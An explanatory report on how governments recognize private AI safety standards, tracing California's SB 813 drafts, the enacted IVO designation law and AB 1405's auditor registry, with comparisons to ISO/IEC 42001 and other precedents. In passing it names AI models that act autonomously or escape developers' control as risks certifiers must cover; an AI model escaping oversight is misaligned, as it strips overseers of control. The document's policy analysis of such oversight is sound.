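# Government recognition of private AI safety standards: California's scheme and the precedents in product safety, aviation and finance

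## What it means for a government to recognize a private standard

Private bodies write many of the safety standards that engineers and manufacturers use, from the strength of a hard hat to the wiring of a house. These are voluntary standards, published requirements that no law obliges anyone to follow. A government recognizes a private standard, or a private checker, when an official act gives it some effect in law. For example, an agency may adopt a standard in a regulation, a public buyer may write one into a contract, or a legislature may promise lighter treatment to companies that comply. American legislators have recently tried to extend this method to artificial intelligence, most visibly in California, where drafts of a bill, SB 813, proposed private certification of AI developers and the governor signed a law on the subject in September 2026.

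A voluntary standard gains legal effect when someone with public authority attaches a consequence to following or ignoring it. The text of the standard need not change. The consequence can range from giving a lawyer a point to argue to imposing a binding duty.

### Five jobs

Any such scheme involves five jobs, which different bodies can do. First, someone has to write the standard. Second, a public authority has to recognize it. Third, someone has to check whether a product, system or company meets it. A private body that does this is called a certifier in this report, though it may be known locally as an auditor, laboratory or notified body, and certification is its written statement that the product, system or company passed. Fourth, a higher body may examine the certifier and find it competent and independent, which is called accreditation. Fifth, someone has to act when a certificate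 proves wrong, by withdrawing it, pulling the product from sale, penalizing the certifier or compensating anyone who was hurt.

People tend to run these jobs together, and a phrase like "government-approved" can refer to almost any of them. A government that recognizes a standard has not approved any certifier, and may not want one. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) calls checking "conformity assessment" and counts a supplier's own declaration as one form of it, alongside outside certification and accreditation. It does not generally prefer outside checks to a supplier's own. The job of dealing with bad certificates is probably the easiest to leave unassigned, since nobody needs it when the scheme opens.

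### Grades of legal effect

Voluntary standards get much of their legal weight from negligence law. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. A court must decide what reasonable care required, and to do so it can compare the defendant's conduct with a published standard.

That use in court is the weakest of five grades of legal effect, set out here from weakest to strongest.

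| Grade | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in court | A judge or jury may weigh the standard, and may disregard it | A worker hurt by a collapsing shelf proves that the maker skipped the trade's published load test |
| Presumption or defense | Following the standard helps the company by a fixed rule | In European Union product law, a maker that follows an officially recognized standard enjoys a presumption that the product is lawful |
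| Condition of a government contract | A supplier that falls short cannot win or keep the contract | A federal buyer requires a supplier to run a quality system that meets ISO 9001 |
| Accepted way of meeting a legal duty | The law sets the duty, and an agency agrees that the standard satisfies it | The Federal Aviation Administration accepts standards from ASTM, a private body, as one way to show that a small airplane meets its rules |
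| Incorporation by reference | The standard becomes part of a binding rule | Federal workplace rules name a private standard that employees' hard hats must meet |

The second row contains two legal devices. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court must draw unless the other side disproves it. An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. Both matter most when evidence is scarce, because the side with the burden of proof usually loses.

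A standard can serve as evidence in court even if no legislature has considered it. *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a lawyers' briefing on the legal site Mondaq, covers a draft guide to AI cybersecurity from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. Although the draft is not binding, the lawyers advised companies to treat it as an early sign of how regulators, auditors and plaintiffs may judge "reasonable" practice. No court has to share this forecast, but companies often act on such forecasts.

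When a government incorporates a private standard by reference, people must obey a text that a private body owns and sells. Weaker grades of recognition mostly avoid this problem. Federal law requires that an incorporated text be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. When OMB revised its policy, some commenters wanted every incorporated standard to be free online, and others wanted to keep the existing arrangement. OMB left the definition of "reasonably available" to the Office of the Federal Register, which since 2014 has required agencies to summarize the material and explain where readers can find it. The leading AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is 51 pages long and costs 225 Swiss francs.

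### The federal preference for consensus standards

In the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, Congress told US federal agencies to carry out their policies using technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" rather than their own. An agency may make an exception if using such a standard would conflict with other law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send the Office of Management and Budget an explanation.

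OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in January 2016, tells agencies how to apply the statute. OMB's reasons for using private standards are mostly economic: the government saves the cost of writing its own, suppliers face fewer special requirements, and agencies gain expertise they lack. The exception for "impractical" standards is wide. It covers any standard that would be inadequate or ineffectual for the agency's purpose, or simply less useful than another, so an agency with decent reasons can decline to use one but must report that it did. NIST still collects these reports, and in October 2025 it issued the *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*.

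The word "consensus" has a technical meaning in the circular. The body that writes the standard must have five attributes:

- openness, so that interested parties can take part on equal terms;
- balance, so that no single interest dominates the decisions;
- due process, including notice of meetings, time to review drafts and a fair way of settling conflicting views;
- an appeals process for procedural complaints;
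- consensus itself, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

All five concern the process of writing the standard. A committee can meet them all and still agree on a weak standard, so OMB separately tells agencies to consider, case by case, how much a standard protects public health and safety.

In 2004 Congress gave standards bodies with the same five attributes a different benefit, protection from "per se" antitrust liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove that an agreement caused economic harm. Standards bodies raise antitrust concerns because they bring rivals together to agree on rules for their own market. When the company NSS sued AMTSO, an anti-malware standards group, AMTSO claimed this protection through its member Symantec (Competition Policy International, 2019). In June 2019 the Justice Department intervened to argue that the court should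 not dismiss the per se claims yet, because whether AMTSO qualified for the protection was a disputed question of fact.

The statute and the circular govern federal agencies, not states, so California's legislature can recognize any standard it chooses, including one that would fail the federal test.

### AI standards that a government could recognize

The best-known American text is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a general guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. A federal agency published it, so it is not a private standard, but it is voluntary and companies use it much as they would a private one. NIST is now revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In April 2026 the agency also released a concept note for a version aimed at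 operators of critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. A state law that cited the framework without specifying an edition would therefore refer to a text that a president can have rewritten.

There is also no official certificate for following it, as Anda Bologa observes in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). This helps to explain the commercial success of ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, published this standard in December 2023. It covers an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organization handles AI. An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for handling risk, under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026),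 and a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits in between. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold one.

ISO writes the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and leaves certification to others. In July 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them (ISO, 2025). The contents list of ISO/IEC 42006 includes conflicts of interest, auditor competence, audit length, complaints, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. In January 2026 the British accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution.

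AIUC-1 is narrower and more hands-on. It applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that contributes to the standard, says certification involves quarterly red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and an annual review of legal, technical and operational controls. An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. According to the Alliance, it starts with a choice of which agents to examine, typically the riskiest, and the AIUC team then looks for gaps and helps the client close them. AIUC, the company behind the standard, also accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, so a government that recognized AIUC-1 would have to decide whether to accept one firm in all these roles.

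Large AI developers also publish their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), proposals of this type tie a pause or extra safeguards to technical findings, such as a test showing that a model has a dangerous ability. A framework written by a single developer cannot meet the federal definition of a consensus standard, but an agency might still consider it, since the circular allows for other widely used standards where no consensus standard would do the job.

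### Management standards and performance standards

A management standard sets requirements for how a company runs itself, such as what processes it must have. A performance standard sets requirements for results, such as keeping a system's risk below a stated level. For car brakes, a performance standard would set the distance in which a car must stop from a given speed. A management standard would require the manufacturer to test its brakes, record the failures, put someone in charge of them and review the records each year. A factory could meet the management standard and still produce a car with poor brakes, at least for a while.

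OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, mainly because they let companies choose their methods. The 1995 Act also counts "management systems practices" as technical standards, so a federal agency could use either type.

The internationally established AI standard with accredited certifiers, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management standard. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage risk across an organization "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Developers' own frameworks are closer to performance standards, but the company picks the threshold, usually runs the test and may revise both. AIUC-1 is somewhere between the two, with regular testing of the actual system.

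Performance standards for AI are scarce partly because the risks are hard to measure, and not only because the shortage suits industry. A car's stopping distance is easy to measure and plainly connected to crashes, but there is no agreed equivalent for the chance that a general-purpose model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developers' control. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line even for one risk, the automation of AI research. One thought that making the line more precise moved it further from the danger that had prompted it. If that is right, a legislature that wants a performance standard for AI may get a precise measure of the wrong thing. The objection applies less clearly to narrower risks, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because testers can at least count how often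 that happens.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

In January 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained such a certificate. The certifier was Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (Anthropic, 2025). Four of the five jobs were therefore filled. ISO and IEC wrote the standard, Schellman checked, the board vouched for Schellman, and Schellman could withdraw the certificate if it proved wrong. Only recognition was missing, because customers might care about the certificate, but it did not depend on any government's decision.

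The certificate is evidence about the company, because an outside auditor looked for assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records, monitoring and a way of responding to problems, and was satisfied. It would be worrying if a developer had none of these. The company itself sets the certificate's scope, which determines how much of the business the auditor examines. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered four named services. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates have a much broader scope, covering model development as well as products.

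Certification to the ISO (2023) standard is much weaker evidence about an AI model than about how its developer is managed. The standard lets an organization set its own AI objectives and omit controls from the annex if it documents a justification. For example, testers might get a developer's model to give usable instructions for making a toxin in 5 of 100 attempts. If the company had decided beforehand to tolerate up to 10, documented the test, had its managers approve the limit, and assigned a named person to monitor the figure, an auditor would have little ground in the standard for objecting that 5 is too many. A rival whose model gave such instructions once in 100 attempts would fail if it had kept no records.

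That is an extreme case, and a good auditor would question where the 10 came from. Other papers describe much the same limit. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes an additional assessment for AI in physical machinery such as robotaxis, starts from the premise that the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the European Union's AI Act, because that law sets requirements for individual systems.

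Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of computer products, a laboratory examines one version of a product in one configuration against written requirements. *SoK* (2026), a review of how these evaluations go wrong, points out that even after this testing, the certificate does not guarantee that the product has no vulnerabilities and does not extend to the next version. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, is not tied to any version of a model. A developer can release several new models during the certificate's three-year term, and the yearly audit will look at how the company handled them.

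How much legal effect the certificate has therefore matters a great deal. If a court admits it as evidence, the jury can hear about the company's procedures and the 5 in 100, and decide for itself. If a legislature makes it a complete defense, the injured person loses the case because of an audit that didn't require anyone to decide whether the model was safe enough.

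## The California commission that was proposed

In March 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed making a private certificate a complete defense to most injury claims over AI. His bill, SB 813, had begun that February as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page that collects the drafts, votes and committee analyses. McNerney rewrote the AI version three times in the next fifteen months. The rewrites removed the certificate's legal effect and gave the state more of the work, through a commission that would at first have chosen the certifiers and, in a later version, would have written the standards itself.

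### Regulatory markets and Fathom

The plan comes from an idea that legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, published in 2019 and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought that legislatures and agencies know too little about AI to write good technical rules, and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires AI companies to hire one. The regulators compete for clients by finding better or cheaper ways to reach the government's targets.

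Suppose a state decides that driving software may cause no more than one serious injury per 10 million miles. One private regulator might rely on simulations and another on monitoring cars in use. Each carmaker would have to hire one of them, and a regulator whose clients caused too many injuries would lose its license. Competition between regulators is fairly safe as long as the state sets the target and can measure the harm, which is easy for cars but very hard for the worst risks of general-purpose models.

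Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, brought a version of this idea to the legislature by sponsoring SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside organization that proposes it and campaigns for it. Fathom also had a stake in the outcome. In April 2025 it told the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers.

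Unlike Hadfield and Clark's design, Fathom's version would not have required companies to hire a certifier, and the state would not have set the targets. The January 2026 draft, for example, required each would-be certifier to propose its own definition of acceptable risk, with matching measurements and target levels. The state could accept or reject the plan but not modify it.

### Four drafts

The 2025 drafts called a certifier a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO). From January 2026 the name was independent verification organization (IVO).

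| Draft | Who recognizes certifiers | Who writes the standards | Who certifies | What a certificate earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General, for three years at a time | Each MRO, in its own plan | The MRO | An affirmative defense to injury and property claims |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General, for three years at a time | Each MRO, within minimum requirements from the Attorney General | The MRO | A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
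| January 2026 | A new state commission, for three years at a time | Each IVO, in its own plan | The IVO | No fixed legal benefit |
| June 2026 | A state agency, by criteria that a seven-member commission sets | The commission, which also takes proposals from outside experts | Auditors for the minimum standard, IVOs for the advanced one | No fixed legal benefit |

In the March 2025 draft, an MRO's plan had to cover certain dangers, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and models that act on their own or escape. The Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO and would learn about its independence mainly from the MRO's audits of itself. A designation could end early if, for instance, the MRO systematically ignored its plan or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

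The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025, after McNerney agreed to amendments. The amendments replaced the defense with a presumption and required the Attorney General to write regulations on conflicts of interest and on what a plan must contain. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back in May, and it did not move again until the new year.

McNerney's January 2026 draft deleted the liability provision and let a California AI Standards and Safety Commission choose the certifiers. The commission would also have recommended what state agencies should require when they buy AI, so a certificate might eventually have helped a company win contracts. The Senate passed this draft 31–7 on January 27. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the staff summary for that vote, lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet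 as opponents, along with the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two groups on the other side of most technology disputes.

The June 2026 draft changed more than personnel. It would have had the commission write standards as well as oversee the people who apply them. This would have moved one of the five jobs in any such scheme, writing the standard, from private bodies to a public one.

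### One lawsuit under the first three drafts

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff applied the March 2025 draft to a hypothetical case, in an analysis that CalMatters reproduces. A developer obtains a certificate for driving software and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The buyer notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family sues both companies.

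Under ordinary negligence law, the family must convince the jury that, more likely than not, a company was careless and its carelessness contributed to the death. The jury weighs any certificate alongside the other evidence.

Under the March 2025 draft, the companies would have won just by proving that the software was certified on the day of the collision, however careless they had been, unless the family could prove intentional misconduct. Sending out cars with known faults is reckless, but the fleet company did not mean to kill anyone, and the staff concluded that the family could recover from neither company. The bill's only penalty was that the MRO might lose its designation. The staff also pointed out that the fleet company would have had a reason to avoid examining the software, so that nobody could show the company had caused harm on purpose.

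The May 2025 draft protected only developers, so it would not have helped the fleet company. If the developer had shown its certificate, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. To overcome the presumption, the family would have needed only to introduce admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, such as a test log in which the software missed pedestrians at night. The jury would then have weighed the case in the usual way. The family had to bring evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption would probably have changed few results, apart from ending some weak suits early. It would also have been little use against a claim that the software was a defective product, because California allows such claims without proof of carelessness. The March defense would have defeated that claim too, since its only exception was for claims of intentional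 misconduct.

Under the January 2026 draft, ordinary law again applies to the family and both companies. The companies can show the jury the certificate, and the family can challenge it, perhaps by proving that the IVO never tested the software at night. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, argued for this outcome in 2025, saying that courts already take good industry standards into account.

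The three drafts differ mostly in who bears the loss when a certifier makes a mistake. If the certifier missed a fault that a careful developer would have caught, the March 2025 draft left the family with the loss, while the January 2026 draft let the family try to recover it from the companies.

### Seats and powers

The June draft put the commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was about to open, and gave the agency until July 1, 2027 to set up the commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on July 1, 2026, describes the commission's seven seats and the changes McNerney accepted at that hearing.

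| Seat | Who fills it, June 16 draft | Who fills it, July 2 draft |
|---|---|---|
| A business that develops or uses AI, with more than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| A business that develops or uses AI, with fewer than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| An academic who researches AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers' interests | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
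| Accounting | President of the state Board of Accountancy, or a delegate | Governor, who must choose an accountant with experience of checking AI |
| Attorney General, or a delegate | By office | By office |

The January draft barred commissioners from working for an AI developer, owning shares in one except through a fund, or taking a job with an IVO for a year after leaving the commission. The June draft dropped these rules and reserved two seats for business. Either seat could have gone to a business that only uses AI, such as a hospital or a bank, instead of a large developer.

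The June and July drafts gave the commission these powers:

- to write standards that auditors would use to assess AI systems, starting with systems that state law already regulates;
- to evaluate advanced safety standards that independent experts submit;
- to set the criteria by which an auditor qualifies as an IVO;
- to set procedures for suspending or removing auditors from a state register;
- to run voluntary pilot programs that would show whether the standards work;
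- to publish all of this and revise it regularly.

The commission would have had no power to order an audit, inspect a model, fine a company or stop a release. SB 813 would take effect only if the legislature also passed AB 1405, which created the register of auditors. If AB 1709 passed, a different commission would take over the work.

The bill required the commission to write two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" tests whether a system meets the state laws that apply to it. An "advanced safety standard" tests whether the system substantially exceeds that minimum and achieves demonstrable results. For example, California already requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. An auditor using a minimum standard might check that the protocol exists and that staff follow it. An IVO using an advanced standard might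 also measure how often the chatbot gives a dangerous reply. The advanced tier was therefore the part of the bill closest to a performance standard, and it would have been the hardest to write.

### The argument for the commission

The case for the commission and its certifiers rests on four claims: that private experts can keep up with AI, that they know more than the state, that companies will choose to submit to them, and that the state will remain in charge. Anyone who rejects one of these claims has a reason to prefer ordinary regulation or lawsuits.

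Supporters' main argument is speed. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that a technical rule in a statute can go out of date before it takes effect. A standing body can revise a published standard without a new law. SB 813's history supports this argument, since the legislature took about a year and a half to settle on a text. But a public commission is slower than a private certifier, so the bill lost some of the speed Fathom had advertised when the June draft gave the commission the main job of writing the standards.

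The claim about expertise is also a strong argument for private certifiers, because few people know how to test an advanced model and most of them do not work for a state government. But the same scarcity would probably make the state hesitate to discipline those certifiers. A regulatory market needs several able regulators. Fathom expected only a handful of qualified MROs, and a coalition of consumer and children's groups doubted that there was any besides Fathom. If three organizations can do the work, a state that disqualifies one of them loses a third of its capacity.

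The claim about incentives changed most between drafts. In March 2025 companies had a strong reason to seek a certificate, because it would defeat lawsuits. Without that protection, Fathom relied on the competitive advantage of certification. TechNet objected in January 2026 that the scheme now lacked clear incentives. That was a fair description of the text, but companies already pay for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which carry no legal benefit, because customers ask for them. It is much less certain that they would pay for a harder test that might find a flagship model unsafe.

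Public control was at first the weakest of the four. The 2025 drafts gave the Attorney General little to do between designating an MRO and revoking the designation, and Senate Judiciary Committee staff doubted that the office could monitor MROs during that time. The June 2026 draft addressed this weakness better, because a public body would have decided what a safe system is.

### Objections and replies

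The Judiciary Committee's staff predicted a race to the bottom among certifiers. A developer chooses and pays its certifier, so a strict one loses clients to a lenient one. Fathom replies that certification creates a race to the top, since companies can advertise it. That works only if buyers can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, and most buyers of AI cannot. The better reply is that the state would police the certifiers. The January 2026 draft allowed the commission to revoke an IVO's designation if a model it had verified caused material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to check for. This could work for frequent harms, such as bad medical advice, but not for rare disasters, because a lenient certifier and a strict one would have the same clean record until a disaster happened. There are good studies from other industries of how certifiers behave when their clients pay them.

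According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, Fathom also pointed to precedents: the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules; NIST's cybersecurity frameworks; and the LEED ratings for green buildings. These are respectable examples of standards that spread without detailed legislation, but none is a market in which licensed certifiers compete. FASB does not audit anyone, NIST is a federal agency, and LEED is a single rating system. The precedents therefore do little to address the worry about leniency.

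The California Chamber of Commerce raised a different complaint. It doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to write standards for health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. Supporters could reply that the commissioners would not have written the standards alone, because the bill required working groups and allowed outside experts to submit their own standards. The committee's staff still thought the commission might need more people. The Assembly Appropriations Committee later estimated that the scheme would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, partly to pay AI experts. That money would make the Chamber's objection much weaker, but the objection is probably right without it.

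The Chamber also asked how the commission would adopt its standards. When a California agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them, and a court can review the result. SB 813 did not specify whether the commission had to follow this procedure. The standards were voluntary, which a supporter might say made these safeguards unnecessary, but they would have had some force even over companies that never agreed to them. The July 2 draft added that an audit under a published standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a jury could hear about the standard. The committee's staff suggested that McNerney tie the adoption of standards to the ordinary procedure, and the Appropriations Committee's estimate assumed that this would happen. That would have slowed down a scheme that was meant to save time.

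Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, supported the bill on condition that the governor did not control the commission. McNerney accepted an amendment that gave one seat each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. Another amendment let the governor fill the accounting seat, which would have gone automatically to the president of the Board of Accountancy. The governor's share fell from five seats to four out of seven, still a majority, so the amendments only partly met Encode's concern.

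The last major objection was that California should not build its own scheme while national and international standards are unfinished. TechNet and the Chamber made it against the commission, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made it in August 2026 against the simpler bill that replaced the commission. The concern was that companies might face one set of "best practices" in California and others in Ohio and Connecticut. The July 2 draft partly addressed this by telling the commission to align its standards with existing ones where practicable, and to accept audits that companies had already undergone for similar purposes. Fathom argued that if Congress does nothing, California's certificates could become the national standard in practice. The objection is strongest where a good international standard already exists, and weakest for tests of dangerous abilities in advanced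 models, where there was no agreed standard for California to adopt. The California Department of Technology raised a related problem. A 2025 law on frontier developers already required it to advise the legislature on some of the same matters, and it feared that two state bodies would give conflicting advice.

### A ballot proposal for a commission with mandatory powers

While SB 813 waited in the Senate, a Californian named Alexander Oldham proposed a ballot initiative to create a far stronger commission. He filed it on December 1, 2025, and needed 546,651 signatures to put it on the ballot (Ballotpedia, 2025). The amended version, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (25-0034A1), covered companies above certain thresholds, such as a valuation of more than $10 billion.

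The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the cost of ballot proposals, described a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. The commission would have registered frontier AI companies, reviewed their plans for preventing harm, and issued or revoked a certification each year. In limited circumstances, it could have delayed a company's plans to expand its systems' capabilities. It could also have issued emergency orders, imposed fines of up to 20 percent of a company's revenue from California, and certified independent evaluators. Some knowing and willful violations would have been felonies punishable by two to six years in prison.

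Both commissions would have had seven members and dealt with private evaluators. McNerney's would have published voluntary standards, while Oldham's would have decided whether a company's precautions were good enough and could have punished the company if it went ahead without them. They were expected to cost similar amounts, in the tens of millions of dollars a year, but fees and penalties on AI companies would have funded Oldham's, and the state's general budget would have funded McNerney's.

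The California Secretary of State (2026) announced that Oldham could begin collecting signatures on February 4, 2026. On February 26, the state's initiative coordinator told county officials in a memorandum that Oldham had withdrawn the proposal (Hackeling, 2026), so it never reached voters.

McNerney's commission got further. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 11–2 on July 1, 2026. In August, after the Appropriations Committee's estimate, McNerney amended the bill again to remove the commission and give a smaller task to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

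## The California law that was enacted

Under the August 2026 amendments to SB 813, the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, would draw up a procedure for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state would no longer write the minimum or the advanced safety standard. The Senate approved this text 37–0 on August 30. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9 along with a companion bill, AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors.

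Under SB 813, the state approves the organizations that check AI developers (IVOs), but gives no status to any developer, model or product. To be designated, an organization must persuade the agency that it is competent and independent, so designation is a type of accreditation. The law does not provide for a certificate that an IVO could give its clients, although nothing stops an IVO from issuing its own.

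### How an organization becomes an IVO

The final text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, is about 1,700 words long and makes up sections 8898 to 8898.4 of the Government Code. An applicant must show its qualifications, answer the agency's criteria and supply documents that let the agency check its answers. It must also list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The January 2026 draft would also have required each applicant to define acceptable risk and set target levels. Under the final text, an applicant can propose to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice without saying what rate is acceptable. The agency could still ask for a threshold, but the law does not require it to.

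In writing its criteria, the agency must consider at least four things about an applicant:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and choose suitable metrics and methods;
- whether it has people with enough technical expertise;
- whether it finds and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on them.

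The word "consider" gives the agency a lot of discretion. The agency must also look at existing standards, including those written by AI developers, and align its criteria with established auditing standards where practicable. ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for certifiers of AI management systems, is an obvious candidate.

The rule on payment is firmer. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. For example, an IVO could not accept $2 million for an assessment and another $500,000 if the model does well. The developer could still pay the $2 million, dislike the result and hire a more lenient IVO the next year. This kind of pressure is much more common, and the law does little to prevent it.

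The agency must convene working groups on the standards and criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. It is also supposed to consult others "as appropriate", from a list that includes consumer groups, unions, universities and startups. The companies that IVOs will assess are therefore guaranteed a part in shaping the criteria, while consumer groups and unions are not.

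The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation that take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The enacted law drops a ground that was in the January draft, harm caused by a model that the IVO had verified. Dropping it is fairer to a careful IVO that was unlucky, but it also removes the only ground that depended on what happened to the public.

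Starting a year after designation, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to its application or to the governance and funding that affect its independence. It does not have to name the companies the IVO assessed or disclose what the IVO found. The IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

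The law sets a deadline for the criteria but not for the first designation. The agency must post a notice stating that publishing criteria does not mean the state endorses any AI system. Nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or use AI in California.

The law's drafting also leaves it unclear who can apply. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", meaning someone who conducts covered AI audits for others. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The July draft also covered assessments under an advanced safety standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but McNerney dropped that part of the definition along with the advanced standards. A laboratory that only tests whether models can help someone build a weapon may therefore fall outside the definition, although it has exactly the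 expertise the law is meant to draw on. Under another clause, however, an IVO need not audit for compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency". This suggests that the legislature meant to include such laboratories, and the agency will probably read the law that way.

### The auditor registry

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a larger group. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text, which bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit from January 1, 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The agency does not test an auditor's competence first. The auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that lists the standards it applies and the basis for any claims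 about its accuracy. The agency then issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but some customers will treat a state registration number as one anyway.

The rules on conflicts of interest do more to protect customers:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie to the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie.
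- It may not audit its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the client.
- The individuals doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law has no such waiting period. It does prohibit audit firms from silencing or punishing employees who report violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency.

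At the end of the audit, the auditor must give the client a signed report. The report must describe the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, and suggest a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate. It must also cover whether the client has followed its own safety protocols, so far as the audit dealt with them. A section on limitations must list anything the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access or evidence. This section may be the most useful, because it shows readers how much of the system the auditor examined. The report goes only to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years.

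Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its requirements for reports and independence if they follow the California Accountancy Act and the conduct code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the state Board of Accountancy, which investigates. There is a good case for treating accountants differently, since they already have an enforceable code and can lose their licenses. However, they developed that code mostly for auditing financial accounts, and someone who can do that may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's safeguards work.

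For other auditors, the agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer cases to the Attorney General. AB 1405 itself sets no fines.

### Support and opposition

Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, supported the bill throughout. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that Fathom and McNerney's office called the result the first state framework of its kind. AB 1405 had no outside sponsor. In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition, and opposition from industry associations including TechCA. BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems and stands to gain if customers come to trust such audits, also backed the bill, and its founder, Shea Brown, testified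 at a hearing.

According to Citizen Portal, the Transparency Coalition's chief executive, Rob Ellerveld, said at a hearing that businesses would not work without audited financial statements, and compared AI audits to them. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, arguing that AI auditing has no objective standards yet, so a registry would encourage audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust".

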